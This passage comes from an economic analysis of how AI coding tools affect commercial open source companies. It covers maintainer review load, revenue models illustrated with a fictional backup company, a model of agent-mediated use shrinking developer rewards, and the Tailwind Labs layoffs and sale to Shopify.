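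Maintainers save time on each review but have more pull requests to review. If each review takes 40% less time, a maintainer can handle about two thirds more pull requests in the same hours (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67). If submissions grow by more than that, maintainers have to work longer or contributors have to wait longer. Many large projects seem to have passed that point. Hilary Carter reports in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that 64% of maintainers in large projects said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened their review cycles. The reviewers describe changes that look clean at first but don't fit the rest of the program or lack proper tests. A reviewer has to understand such a change before rejecting it, whereas obviously bad code takes only a few seconds to reject.

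Most projects have not settled on a policy for AI-assisted contributions. About a third formally allow them and a tenth ban them, while the rest have no written policy or are still working on one. Three quarters of maintainers use AI themselves to help check contributions. Six in ten contributors say they read AI-written code line by line and test it fully before sending it, but about one in five never mention that they used AI. RedMonk reports that Brian Proffitt's team at Red Hat has started adding questions to pull request forms about whether AI wrote the change and what instructions it received. Proffitt calls these questions speed bumps. They take an honest contributor a minute to answer and may discourage somebody who is sending the same generated patch to fifty projects.

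Some of the extra contributions are welcome. Carter reports that 71% of maintainers think AI makes it easier to start contributing, and a company can find future employees among its contributors. But maintainers were more likely to say that new contributors now need more mentoring than to say they need less. In a commercial project, the company's employees usually do that mentoring.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said in 2025 that worthless AI-written security reports were overwhelming the project. By April 2026 they had stopped, and he was getting more and more good reports, nearly all of them written with the help of AI. Better models are probably much of the reason. Good reports also create work, since somebody has to fix the flaws they describe, and some people now argue for closing code because AI finds flaws so easily.

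Jorge Castro works for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, one of the commercial open source report's sponsors, and helps run Bluefin, a free version of Linux for desktop computers. He told Biberovic (2026), in *You will be busier by a lot*, that AI agents let him do in six hours what used to take six months. The project now merges about 1,600 pull requests a month. Five agents and two people review each one before it reaches Castro, but he still finds around 300 waiting every day. He used to work until the queue was empty, but has had to give that up.

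Bluefin deliberately keeps steps where a person has to approve a change. Castro thinks a project without good review habits will fail if it tries to work this way. He also created a role for volunteers who sort and label incoming issues but don't approve code, which gave some inactive members something useful to do. A company could copy most of this, but it would need to find or pay the reviewers.

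A company could also refuse outside contributions, since an open source licence doesn't oblige it to accept any. The developers of the database program SQLite have long published their code while taking hardly any outside changes. A company that did the same would lose some free help and perhaps some goodwill, but its engineers would spend less time reviewing other people's code.

### Security reviews that fall behind

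Security reviewers check whether a change could let attackers in. In the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) survey mentioned earlier, 58% of teams shipped code faster than security reviews could keep up, and 60% had more external packages because of AI assistants.

Both figures again depend on what respondents believe about their own teams. A team could count its packages, but it would have to guess how many it would have without AI. "Faster than reviews can keep up" is even vaguer, since it could mean that a few reviews happen a week late or that most changes never get one. Goodtech's *Code généré par l'IA* summarises the same finding as 58% of teams shipping code before any check, a much more serious claim that the original wording doesn't support. Many teams already shipped code faster than their security staff could review it before they used AI, so AI can't be responsible for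 the whole 58%.

One of the survey's sponsors, ActiveState, sells vetted open source packages to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the finding about packages. ActiveState's *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than Security Can Review It* (2026) describes the company as both a sponsor of the study and a contributor to it. Still, the finding fits how coding assistants work. When asked to write code that reads a spreadsheet, an assistant will often add a ready-made package, and the developer may not notice. The team then has to watch for faults in that package and install its updates for as long as the product exists. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) links AI coding tools to growth in this kind of upkeep.

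OpenSSF advises teams never to trust an AI-written patch without automated tests and human review. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, about a third of pull requests got no human review by April 2026, and AI had written around 90% of them. That may be a reasonable risk for a business that runs its software on its own servers and can undo a bad change within minutes. A commercial open source company often ships software that customers install themselves, and it can't remove a faulty version from a bank's data centre. It has good reason to keep more human review and accept a smaller gain in speed.

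Other organizations' security backlogs are a business opportunity for the same companies. A team with too many packages and too few reviewers may be willing to pay for tested updates, which a support subscription provides.

### Whether more output brings in more money

The outside evidence makes the 73% easy to believe as a share of companies. A founder only had to think that AI had helped productivity, and even a saving of a few percent would justify that answer. Demirer and colleagues found large gains in coding among ordinary GitHub users, and He and colleagues found them in a company that measured its output closely. It is a little surprising that 27% of founders did not name productivity. Some of them may run small projects in which outside contributions offset the savings, or sell services that involve little programming.

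There is much less evidence that these companies now deliver twice as much to their customers. Most of the measured gain is in code and pull requests, and much of it disappears before release. The founders' impressions can't settle the question, given how badly the developers in METR's study misjudged AI's effect on their own speed.

Development output is even less directly tied to revenue. A customer with a support contract pays the same yearly fee whether the company merges 500 changes or 1,000, and may prefer fewer because each update needs testing before it is used in a hospital or a payment system. More output raises revenue if it includes something that existing customers will pay extra for or that attracts new ones. Otherwise, the main benefit is that the company can do the same work at lower cost.

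That saving can be substantial. Suppose a company with $10 million in sales employs 20 developers at $150,000 each. If every developer became 1.46 times as productive, about 14 could do the work of 20. The company would save roughly $945,000 in pay and spend about $140,000 of that on AI tools at the rate He and colleagues observed, leaving about $800,000, or 8% of sales, with no change in revenue. This estimate assumes that pull requests are a fair measure of a developer's work, that reviewing takes no extra time, and that the company is willing to let six people go.

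If the company keeps all 20 developers instead, its AI bill comes to about $205,000 a year, and sales have to rise by at least 2% to cover it. That is a small increase for a growing company. But the company also has to find people who will pay for the extra features, and the marketplace data give some reason for caution, since a larger supply of applications did not bring more use. A founder in this position could truthfully report higher productivity and a positive effect from AI even if sales did not grow that year.

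## How the companies earn money and why most combine several models

Whether AI raises a company's sales depends a good deal on what it sells. According to extracts from the survey on Slashdot, 63% of the companies earn money from support and services, 49% from managed cloud and 43% from open core, and 65% use two or more revenue models. These percentages are shares of companies rather than of revenue, so a company with one small support contract counts toward the 63%.

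The figures also imply that some companies earn money in other ways, unless about a tenth of all the companies have no revenue model yet. If 65 out of 100 companies have at least two models and the other 35 have one, they have at least 165 models in total, but the three shares add up to only 155.

A company can earn money through dual licensing, which means offering the same code under both an open source licence and a commercial one. Wasserman (2026) describes this model in *The Evolution of Commercial Open Source Software*, a short history for the Linux Foundation. The makers of the database MySQL let developers use it under an open source licence, but required them to buy a commercial licence once they were ready to release a commercial product of their own. MySQL sold for $1 billion in 2008, and Wasserman credits the sale with drawing venture capital into the field.

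### Support and services

Support customers pay for someone to be responsible when the software fails, and their contracts usually promise a reply within a set number of hours. In the Linux Foundation's *The State of Open Source Software in 2025* (2025), 71% of organisations expected a reply in less than 12 hours for open source software that their business runs on.

Most of the cost of providing support is staff. Keeping one engineer on duty at every hour of the week takes more than four full-time employees (168 hours ÷ 40), before allowing for holidays and illness. Promising a response within 12 hours takes fewer people, but someone still has to check for requests on Sundays. A company with ten contracts can hardly afford this, but one with 500 can, because most customers seldom call and the same staff can serve them all.

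Anyone who understands the code can sell support for it. OpenLogic supports programs that other people wrote, and in 2006 Oracle began selling support for its own copy of Red Hat's Linux for less than Red Hat charged. Such competitors can charge less because they pay little or nothing towards developing the software. The original company still has the advantage of employing people who can get a fix into the next official release.

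### Managed cloud

Customers of a managed cloud service pay the company to handle server failures at any hour. The company usually charges by the amount of storage and computing power the customer uses, so the bill grows with the customer's business.

Each new customer needs more computing power, which the company typically rents from a large cloud provider such as AWS. The accounts of MongoDB, a listed database company, give an idea of the cost. In the quarter ending 31 October 2026, its revenue was $781.7 million and its gross profit $566.9 million, according to EconoTimes' *MongoDB Raises Fiscal 2027 Outlook as Revenue Grows 24%* (2026). Providing its products and services therefore cost about $215 million, or 27% of revenue. The growth rates of its product lines imply that Atlas, its managed cloud service, brings in roughly three quarters of its revenue.

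The same cloud providers can also be the most dangerous competitors. AWS can host an open source database on its own machines, while the database's developers have to pay AWS's prices to rent them. Many customers already have an account with AWS and can add the database to their monthly bill without negotiating a new contract. Bleasel mentions a similar case. Cloudflare, which sells hosting, could have made its own copy of Next.js, a toolkit for building websites, at any time because Next.js has the permissive MIT licence. Some companies have changed their licences to stop such competition.

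### Open core

An open core company has to pay programmers to write and maintain the paid features, but serving an extra customer who runs the software on their own servers costs almost nothing. Open core therefore usually has the highest gross margin of the three models.

When a company charges for features missing from its free version, a competitor can undercut it by writing similar features and giving them away. In 2019, AWS released a free package for Elasticsearch with security functions similar to those that Elastic, its developer, was charging for. Two months later, Elastic made its own basic security functions free.

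Deciding which features to include in the free product is difficult. If it lacks something a single developer needs, few people will adopt it, but if it has everything a bank needs, the bank has no reason to pay. Companies often solve this by charging for features that a bank with 20,000 employees needs but a start-up with five can manage without, such as central logins or a record of who changed what.

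GitLab, which makes a platform for storing and reviewing code, has long assigned features to pricing tiers according to who is most likely to buy them. It puts features for individual developers in the free version, features for managers in a paid tier, and features for executives in the most expensive tier. This rule is easy to apply, and it lets GitLab charge the people who control budgets. The results can still be unpopular, particularly for security features, because a small company may need protection as much as a bank does.

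The company also has to consider how easily an outsider could write the feature. Suppose a volunteer submits a free version of the central login. The company's employees decide whether to accept it, and if they do, they give away something their employer sells. If they refuse too many useful contributions, volunteers may leave or start a fork.

### How the three fit together

Heron, a fictional company, makes an open source program for backing up databases. About 10,000 organisations use it, and 290 of them pay.

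| Model | Paying customers | Price per year | Revenue | Direct cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 40 | $25,000 | $1.0m | $0.6m | $0.4m |
| Managed cloud | 200 | $10,000 | $2.0m | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| Open core | 50 | $20,000 | $1.0m | $0.3m | $0.7m |
| Total | 290 | | $4.0m | $1.9m | $2.1m |

The direct costs are four support engineers, $700,000 in server rental, two engineers to look after the servers, and two programmers for the paid features. Each employee costs $150,000 a year. Heron also spends $1.5 million on ten programmers for the free program and $500,000 on sales and administration, which leaves a profit of $100,000.

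At its current size, Heron could not pay its ten programmers from any one of the three models. It could try to double its cloud business and drop the other two, but many of its customers would not move to the cloud. A hospital that has to keep patient data on its own machines will never buy the cloud service, though it may well pay for support and central logins. A small web agency wants the cloud service and not the other two. By selling all three, Heron earns money from both kinds of customer while developing the main program only once.

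The models can also conflict. When Heron makes its program easier to install, customers have less reason to buy support. If it makes a paid feature free to attract new users, it may lose revenue from customers who were paying for that feature. A small company also has to sell, price and staff each model separately, which may be why 35% of respondents don't use more than one.

### Differences by size and funding

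Among companies with less than $5 million in annual recurring revenue, 35% earn money from managed cloud, compared with 66% of those above $20 million. The Linux Foundation concludes in its announcement that companies "stack models as they grow". That conclusion may be wrong even if the data are correct, because the survey compared different companies in the same year and did not follow them over time.

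Large companies in the survey could be more likely than small ones to offer a managed cloud service even if no company added one as it grew. In a hypothetical group of 90 companies that never change their revenue models, 41 offer a cloud service from the start and 49 do not. If 20 of the 41 and 10 of the 49 grow past $20 million while the rest stay below $5 million, then 67% of the large companies and 35% of the small ones have a cloud service. This matches the survey's pattern almost exactly, but only because companies that started with a cloud service were more likely to grow.

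The way companies count revenue could also explain part of the gap. A cloud customer's payment includes the cost of the servers, much of which the company passes on to a provider such as AWS. A customer who runs the same software on its own servers pays for them separately. With the same number of users, a cloud company will therefore report higher revenue and is more likely to be in the top group. Recurring revenue also excludes one-off consulting projects, which makes companies that mainly sell services look smaller.

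Some companies add revenue models over time. MongoDB was already selling subscriptions to customers who ran its database themselves when it launched Atlas, its hosted database service, in 2016, about nine years after the company was founded. The foundation could find out how common this is by asking founders when they started each model, or by surveying the same companies again after they have grown.

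Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference between smaller and larger companies. For example, if the survey included 100 companies below $5 million and 50 above $20 million, the gap of 31 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 16 points.

The difference by funding is less certain. Open core is a source of income for 53% of companies with venture capital and 38% of the others. These groups have an estimated 75 and 150 respondents, so the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the true gap could be close to zero. If the gap is real, it may be because open core appeals to investors, who look for businesses whose costs grow more slowly than their sales. Investors may have picked companies that already used open core, or pushed companies towards it after investing.

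### What AI does to support and managed cloud

AI assistants can now answer many of the questions that people used to ask a support engineer. They do this especially well for open source software, because the code, the manuals and years of public discussion are available for training. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that new questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help, fell from about 113,000 a month in 2022 to 986 in September 2026. The decline began before ChatGPT, with a 37% drop between 2017 and 2022, so AI didn't cause all of it.

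Demand for free answers on a website is a poor guide to demand for paid support contracts. A bank buys support mainly so that it can hold a company to its promise to help if the bank's database loses data. Answering routine questions costs the support company money, so its profit rises if customers ask an AI assistant instead and keep paying the same fee. But a customer who has not called for a year may ask for a discount or cancel at renewal. Contracts that mostly offer advice on how to use the software are probably at greater risk than those that guarantee repairs.

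Managed cloud has the clearest reason to grow, because people are building far more applications with AI and many of those applications need a hosted database or search engine. At Supabase, AI tools already create most new databases. But a database that its owner soon abandons earns very little, and it may cost the company money if the first database is free. The number of databases still in use and paid for months later is therefore a better indicator of income than the number created.

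AI could also make managed cloud hosting less attractive. Customers pay extra for it because running a database takes skill and attention, and an AI agent can do part of that work on a rented server. For now, the customer still needs somebody to take over when the agent makes a mistake. If agents become reliable enough to run a database without that help, cloud companies will have to charge closer to what their servers cost.

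### Customers who build the paid features themselves

Open core companies have long worried that competitors might copy their paid features, and now their customers might do so too. Malo and colleagues examine whether coding agents could lead organisations to build software they would otherwise have bought. A customer needs to reproduce only the functions it uses, and it knows its own work well enough to judge whether the result is good enough.

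Malo and colleagues set out the comparison as an equation. If monthly costs stay constant, the cost of building and using a tool for *T* months is

*B* + *V* + *M* + *T*(*h* + *m*) + *λF*,

where *B* is the cost of writing the tool, *V* of checking it and *M* of moving over to it, *h* and *m* are the monthly costs of hosting and maintenance, and *λF* is the expected cost of failure. The cost of buying includes the price, the work of connecting and administering the product, and the cost of being tied to the vendor. Building makes sense when it is cheaper overall, after an allowance for things that are hard to price, such as trust and convenience. Malo and colleagues call the set of tasks that pass this test the software substitution frontier.

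Suppose one of Heron's open core customers considers building the paid features itself. Over three years, it would pay Heron $60,000 and spend $5,000 on setup and administration. To build its own version, it would spend $4,000 on writing the code, $12,000 on checking it, $2,000 on switching to it and $1,000 a month on hosting and maintenance. It also estimates a 5% chance of a $200,000 failure, which adds $10,000. Building would cost $64,000 in total, only $1,000 less than buying, so most customers would keep buying to avoid the trouble.

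The customer would save only another $4,000 if AI made writing the code free, but $18,000 if it halved the monthly costs, which would make building clearly cheaper. Heron's open core income therefore depends less on how fast agents write code than on how well they maintain it over the years.

Open core companies are more exposed than most software vendors to the risk that customers will build their own replacement for the paid product. A customer replacing a closed product has to build all the functions it needs, while Heron's customers already have the main program and its source code and would only have to add what is missing. They could also publish the addition, and every other customer could then use it for free. But Heron regularly changes the main program, so whoever built the addition has to make sure it still works after each new version.

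### Whether customers have stopped buying

Malo and colleagues found plenty of evidence that building software has become easier. In one test, recent AI models had up to five hours to build a web application from a short description, and they scored between 86% and 92% on checks of its functions. Finishing a reliable product is harder. In the autumn of 2026, the developers of the open source Craft suite used agents to produce 12 applications aimed at products such as Photoshop and Excel. After 12 days of public work, the suite had more than 2.6 million lines of code, but by the project's own ratings, the typical application was 50% ready for real use.

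Evidence is mixed on whether coding agents reduce software purchases. In a McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite, with 1,719 responses from May and June 2026, 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because its staff could build what it needed with coding agents. Respondents could say yes even if their organisation had skipped only one small tool, so the figure doesn't measure how much money vendors lost. Another survey covered 13,338 developers who build software for their own organisations. Most wrote small scripts or tools for their team, and only 18.6% said they were replacing paid vendors.

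US national accounts show no general move away from buying software. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of private software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. But the statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers. If the same developers build twice as much with AI, that value stays the same, so these accounts may not capture the change that Malo and colleagues are looking for.

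Malo and colleagues call the near-total disappearance of paid application software by 2036 an extreme hypothesis and do not forecast it. If their warning is right, new surveys should find by 2028 that more than 18.6% of in-house builders are replacing vendors, and by 2031 the most exposed vendors should have trouble with prices or sales. If agents keep improving and neither happens, the warning was wrong and customers were paying for more than the code.

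Bleasel argues that the value of open source lies in things other than the code. His argument works well for support and managed cloud, but it is weaker for open core, where customers pay for code they cannot get for free.

Some open source companies may gain from customers who want to stop buying closed products. Malo and colleagues chose 12 commercial products, nearly all of them closed, and counted open source projects that could replace them. They found up to 575, a third of which had appeared since February 2025. Few have attracted many users. The exception is Bruno, an alternative to the programming tool Postman, whose yearly installations on one service for Mac users reached 54% of Postman's. Bruno's developers also sell paid editions. But Postman's installations grew too, and Bruno is older than ChatGPT, so AI may have contributed little to its success.

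Suppose these changes all happen to Heron. AI leads half of its support customers to cancel, and Heron lets two of its four support engineers go. Another 20 customers build the open core features themselves, while use of the cloud service grows by 40%. Revenue falls only from $4.0 million to $3.9 million, but profit drops from $100,000 to $20,000, because the open core features cost almost nothing to provide, while the added cloud use means paying for servers. Cloud use would have to grow by about 46% to keep profit where it was. Under the same conditions, a company that earned most of its money from the cloud would do much better, and one that relied on open core could lose a large part of its income.

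### New markets, new income and the listed companies

In the survey, 46% named market expansion as a benefit of AI and 39% named new monetization opportunities. Those shares represent 75 to 104 people and 63 to 88 people, respectively, depending on how many respondents answered the question. "Market expansion" might mean selling in another country or finding customers who build AI applications. A monetization opportunity is also not the same as income, since a founder who plans to charge for an AI feature next year could have chosen that answer.

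Listed companies publish audited accounts every year and unaudited results every quarter, so their figures are a useful check on founders' impressions. Wheatley (2026) reports in *MongoDB beats expectations but its stock tanks on slower growth rate* that MongoDB's revenue rose 24% in the quarter to October 2026. Atlas grew 29%, while sales of Enterprise Advanced, the version that customers run themselves, and other products grew 10%.

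This fits the idea that AI helps managed cloud most, but a single quarter exaggerates the contrast. Three months earlier, Enterprise Advanced and other products grew 36%, faster than Atlas. Their growth varies from quarter to quarter partly because accounting rules let a company count much of a multi-year licence as revenue at the start. Atlas grew at the same rate in both quarters, so demand was strong but not accelerating.

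MongoDB's chief executive, Dev Ittycheria, credited both ordinary business systems and AI applications for the results. Without separate figures for the two, outsiders can't tell how much of the growth came from AI. The company has also launched a product called Atlas Agent Engine and paid $164 million for Firebolt, an analytics start-up, partly with AI agents in mind. Both are attempts to earn the kind of new income that 39% of founders named, and it is too early to tell how much they will bring in.

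Elastic grew more slowly, with revenue up 15.1% to $478.1 million in the quarter it reported in August 2026, according to StockStory's *Elastic’s (NYSE:ESTC) Q2 CY2026* (2026). A follow-up, StockStory's *ESTC Q2 CY2026 Deep Dive* (2026), lists AI adoption first among the causes of the growth. Elastic still made an operating loss of 4.9% of revenue, compared with 2.3% a year earlier.

Share prices are a poor guide to which companies gain from AI, because they depend on how results compare with what investors expected. Elastic's shares jumped 23% after its results, while MongoDB's fell more than 9% after it reported faster growth and a profit, because investors had got used to growth of 30%.

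Elastic and MongoDB also license their software differently. Elastic has offered the AGPL, an OSI-approved licence, as an option since 2024. MongoDB's licence, which it has used since 2018, is not OSI-approved, so under a strict definition MongoDB, the faster-growing of the two, is no longer open source. GitLab still publishes its core under the MIT licence and sells the rest under proprietary terms.

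MongoDB and Elastic show that a company with a large managed cloud business can keep growing while AI makes code cheap to write, but they are weaker evidence for the typical company in the survey. MongoDB's revenue in one quarter is about 39 times the $20 million a year that put a respondent in the survey's top size group. A company that size can pay for data centres, salespeople and acquisitions that a founder with 20 employees cannot.

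## How free users become customers, and what coding agents change

Most commercial open source companies look for customers among the people who already use their free software. Typically, a developer has a problem, such as storing customer records for a new application. She searches the web, finds an open source database, reads the documentation on the company's website, and installs the database without paying or talking to anyone. If it works, her team builds the application on it.

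Teams don't pay until they reach a limit of the free edition. They may need the application to keep running overnight, while they are asleep, or their security department may insist on central logins, which only the paid edition has. The developer then asks her manager for money, and the manager or a purchasing department signs the contract. The Linux Foundation describes this in its announcement as "developers adopt, executives buy".

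Ideally, businesses can't avoid such a limit, but hobbyists never reach it. Software sellers have used limits for decades. Wasserman describes the shareware that individual programmers wrote for early personal computers. Some programs worked for about a month, after which users had to pay for a key to keep them running. Others had no time limit, and their programmers only asked for donations.

Winning customers this way, without a salesperson, is called product-led growth. It costs little because the same documentation can serve ten developers or ten thousand. The documentation is also often where free users first learn that the company sells something.

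### What "within 12 months" measures

Four out of five companies in the survey convert free users into paying customers within 12 months, according to the Linux Foundation's web page for the report. That is about 180 of the 225 companies, if all of them answered. The figure doesn't measure the share of users who pay. At Heron, the fictional backup company, 290 of 10,000 user organisations pay. If they typically took eight months to sign up, Heron would be among the four in five, even though 97% of its users have never paid. It would still be among them if only 29 organisations paid.

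The foundation's summary doesn't define when the 12 months begin or what counts as a conversion. A company usually can't see who downloads its free program, so many founders probably counted from a later event, such as the first email. If a developer uses the software for two years before emailing the company, and her employer signs a contract three months after that, the founder could answer either three months or 27. A conversion could be a $20 monthly payment or a contract with a bank.

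Young companies also tend to report short times, because a company that began selling 18 months ago can't have a customer who took three years to decide. Companies that never converted anybody have probably closed, so the survey would miss them. Still, the figure suggests that successful companies usually earn some revenue within a year.

AI could shorten the time to conversion while reducing sales. With an agent's help, a team might reach the paid limit in a week instead of two months. The average time to conversion would fall, even if half of the potential customers never learned that a paid product existed.

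### Adding a sales team

The foundation reports that as companies grow, they add enterprise sales to product-led growth, employing people to approach large organisations and negotiate contracts. The survey can't show that individual companies made this change, but the sequence is plausible because a customer such as a bank will want answers about security, changes to the contract and a trial with its own data, and a web page can't provide all of that.

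Building a sales capability was the most common scaling challenge, and 47% of respondents named it. That is about 106 people if everyone answered the question. The margin of error would be 6.5 points even for a random sample.

Heron's accounts show why hiring salespeople is risky. An open core customer pays $20,000 a year, of which $14,000 is left after direct costs. A salesperson who costs $200,000 a year would have to win 15 such customers to pay for themselves in the first year. If customers stay for three years, five are enough, but Heron has to pay the salary long before all the money arrives. Its yearly profit is only $100,000, so one bad hire would mean a loss.

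Salespeople still depend on the free users. A bank where 30 developers already use Heron is much easier to approach than one where nobody has heard of it. The company finds such banks through sign-ups from work email addresses, questions in its forum and visits to its documentation.

### When an agent chooses the software

A developer who wants a booking website can now ask a coding agent to build it. The agent works out that the site needs a database, a login system and a design toolkit. It chooses packages for these based on what its model learned in training or on a few pages it finds by searching the web. Then it adds the packages to the project's list of components, downloads them and writes the code that connects them. The developer tests the finished site and may never find out which packages it uses.

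The company behind one of those packages gets a download and very little else. No one sees the paid product while reading the documentation, asks a question in the forum or leaves an email address. Download counts are also a poor substitute for knowing the users, because an automated test system may download the same package every time it runs.

Downloads grew faster than engagement even before coding agents became common. When the Linux Foundation announced the first edition of its study, it reported that projects had on average seven times as many package downloads after a funding round, but only 27% more contributors. Investors may have picked projects that were about to grow anyway. Still, the figures show that use can grow much more than the number of people a company knows.

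AI agents read documentation too. RedMonk's *Workers at 10, the Agentic Internet, & Slop Forks* (2026), an interview with Rita Kozlov of the hosting company Cloudflare, puts agents' share of web traffic at more than half. Their share of the reading may be smaller, because one question to an agent can trigger dozens of page requests. Still, a company's traffic could grow while its human audience shrinks.

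Coding agents also respond differently from people to paid limits. A person who reaches one can ask a manager for money. An agent without a budget may report the problem to its user, but it may also switch to another package or write the missing feature itself, and then nobody at the customer's company learns that there was something to buy. This is less of a problem for managed cloud, because the agent needs an account to use the service and somebody has to enter payment details once the free allowance runs out.

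### How the model of Koren and colleagues works

Koren and colleagues modelled how this loss of contact affects the supply of open source software. In their model, developers start a project before they know how good it will be, then decide whether to publish it. Publishing has a fixed cost for packaging, documentation and upkeep. Developers keep starting projects until the expected reward only just covers the cost. Each user picks the package that best suits their needs, then decides whether to use it directly or through an agent.

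In the model, only one project in eight is at least twice as good as the weakest, and a project that is twice as good as another attracts about 2.8 times as many users. Attention is at least as uneven in reality. Of about 125 million code collections on GitHub, only 10.3 million had ever received a star, which people give to projects they like.

The share of users who go through an agent depends on how useful a package is that way. If *a* is its usefulness through an agent divided by its usefulness when used directly, the share is

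*v* = *a*³/(1 + *a*³).

The exponent 3 is an estimate of how readily people switch. At that value, half of the users choose an agent when the two ways are equally useful, 70% when the agent is a third better, and 89% when it is twice as good. A modest improvement in agents can therefore lead a large share of users to switch.

Agents make software cheaper to develop, but they also weaken the engagement that brings developers rewards. When 70% of users work through agents (*v* = 0.7), existing software becomes about 49% more useful, but it makes up only about a third of what goes into a new project, so development costs fall by just 12%. The reward per user falls by 70% if only direct users generate rewards.

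The loss of reward outweighs the gain in usefulness because developers respond to it more strongly. Under the paper's preferred estimates, a 1% fall in the reward per user cuts the number of projects started by 1.25%, while a 1% gain in the usefulness of software raises that number by less than 0.4%. The response to rewards is so strong because having fewer projects leaves developers less software to build on, which makes the next project harder to build and reduces the number started further.

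If π is the reward per user and π₀ is its level before agents, developers start at least as many projects as before only if

π/π₀ ≥ (1 − *v*)^0.1.

At *v* = 0.7 the right-hand side is 0.89, so the reward can fall by at most 11%. The number of published packages falls by the same percentage. Lower development costs don't raise that number, because additional projects compete for the same users and a smaller fraction of projects is worth publishing.

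Koren and colleagues assume that the cost of publishing stays fixed, which is questionable now that AI can write documentation and help with maintenance. In their equations, halving that cost would double the number of published packages at any given reward. With the cost halved, a 70% fall in reward would leave 60% of the original number of packages instead of 30%.

### How much other income helps

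Some income doesn't depend on how people reach the software. Let α be the share that comes from such protected sources, for example enterprise licences or grants. Let ρ be the discount on the rest, meaning how much less an agent's user brings in than a direct user. Then

π/π₀ = 1 − (1 − α)ρ*v*.

If half of the income is protected, 70% of use goes through agents, and the users who work through agents bring in no other income, the reward per user falls to 1 − 0.5 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.65 of its former level, a drop of 35%. The table applies the model's formulas to this case and three others, using the paper's preferred estimates.

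| Protected share of income | Reward per user and packages published | Projects started | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −70% | −74% | −36% |
| Half | −35% | −32% | +14% |
| 84% | −11% | 0% | +44% |
| All | 0% | +16% | +57% |

Users benefit from the quality and variety of the packages and from the convenience of using them through an agent. If half of the income is protected, users gain overall even though a third of the published packages disappear. They are worse off only if less than about 35% of income is protected. Koren and colleagues emphasise the 84% needed for developers to start as many projects as before, which is a much stricter test.

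The gap between the two tests depends on how easily one package can replace another. Koren and colleagues found no direct estimate of this for open source, so they borrowed a value of 1.5 from research on video games, though they suspect the true value is lower. If it is 1.2, users would need about 45% of income to be protected. In the model, developers publish too little even without AI because they collect only a small part of the value they create, so the old number of projects isn't an ideal target either.

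The result also depends on how much of a new project agents can draw from existing software. Koren and colleagues treat two thirds as a plausible upper limit. If the share were that high instead of one third, the reward could fall by about 20% before developers started fewer projects, and 72% of income would have to be protected.

Many companies in the survey sell to large organisations, so their risk should be well below that of the top row of the table. Koren and colleagues cite a market report in which large enterprises accounted for more than 69% of the open source services market in 2022. But this figure only shows who the customers are, and the income from large customers isn't protected forever.

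A hypothetical company has 100 support contracts, loses 10% of them each year and wins ten new ones. If 70% of its possible customers no longer come across it because they use coding agents, it wins only three a year. It then has 93 contracts after one year, about 71 after five, and eventually about 30. A founder who filled in the survey during the first year would have seen a loss of at most 7%, which savings on programming could easily outweigh.

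The model is more pessimistic than it needs to be because it has a fixed total number of users, so everyone who goes through an agent is a direct user lost. Agents may bring in people who would never have installed the software themselves. A project with 10,000 direct users could gain about 23,300 more users through agents, bringing the agent share to 70%, without losing any direct users. Only a count of direct users can show whether a company has lost any, and few outsiders can make that count.

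The model compares two end states and gives no date for the decline. Developers were still publishing new projects in 2026. Malo and colleagues counted open source alternatives to commercial products and found that a third of them had appeared since February 2025.

### Paying developers in other ways

Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies share their subscription income with open source developers based on use, much as Spotify pays musicians. Coding agents already record which packages they install, so measuring use wouldn't take much work. In the equation, such payments would lower ρ. But common open source licences don't require payment, and an AI company that paid voluntarily would have higher costs than its competitors. Payment per use would also tempt people to publish packages just to attract agents.

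Donations are another source of protected income. Sentry, which sells software that tracks errors in other programs, raised its yearly budget for open source from $750,000 to $1 million in 2026, according to *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers* (Miricioiu, 2026). At Heron's cost of $150,000 per employee, that would pay for fewer than seven developers, and Sentry divides it among many maintainers and foundations. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations together contribute about $7.7 billion a year, but most of that is their own employees' working time, which a small company can't use to pay its staff.

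### What happened to Tailwind Labs

Tailwind Labs is the model's best-known real example. Koren and colleagues show that weekly downloads of its design toolkit rose steadily while questions about it on Stack Overflow fell. In the statement that Willison reproduced, Adam Wathan said that documentation visits had fallen 40% since early 2023 and that revenue had fallen close to 80%, but he didn't say when the fall in revenue began.

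If both figures cover the same period, the drop in visits that the model describes explains only about half of the lost revenue, because revenue would have fallen by 40% if each visit had stayed as valuable. The rest of the loss probably occurred because AI could replace the paid page designs.

The "75%" in headlines about the layoffs refers to three of Tailwind's four engineers, who made up roughly two fifths of the company's staff. PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue* reports that three co-founders and one engineer remained, and that LinkedIn had listed eight people before. The four who stayed and the three who left make seven, so the LinkedIn figure may have been out of date or included someone who was not an engineer.

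Accounts differ on how AI kept readers away. Slashdot's *Tailwind CSS Lets Go 75% Of Engineers After 40% Traffic Drop* attributes the traffic drop to AI-written answers in search results, whereas The Decoder quotes Wathan on AI's effect on the business in general. People who get an answer in the search results don't need to click through to a site, and a coding agent can remove the need to search at all. Both probably contributed, and either would have cut off the company's only sales channel.

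Slashdot adds that the smaller team couldn't prioritize LLMS.txt, a proposed format for making websites easier for AI systems to read. Adding it would have helped agents use Tailwind correctly, but it would probably also have sent even fewer people to the pages that paid for the work.

Eight months after the layoffs, Tailwind Labs gave up its independence to join the e-commerce company Shopify. Wathan announced the move on 9 September 2026 in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* (2026), saying Shopify would give the toolkit a permanent home. Shopify was bringing the team in-house, according to *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition* (Nichols, 2026). By then, people and automated systems were installing the toolkit more than 110 million times a week.

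Wathan wrote that he had always wanted to develop the toolkit for a real product, and Shopify uses it throughout its own. He didn't present the sale as a rescue, but the offer must have looked more attractive after Tailwind Labs lost most of its revenue. The sale was good for the toolkit's users, because Shopify has its own reasons to pay for maintenance even if nobody buys a page design. But Tailwind Labs failed as a business that sold things to those users. A company whose software mattered less to a large buyer might not have been able to sell itself.

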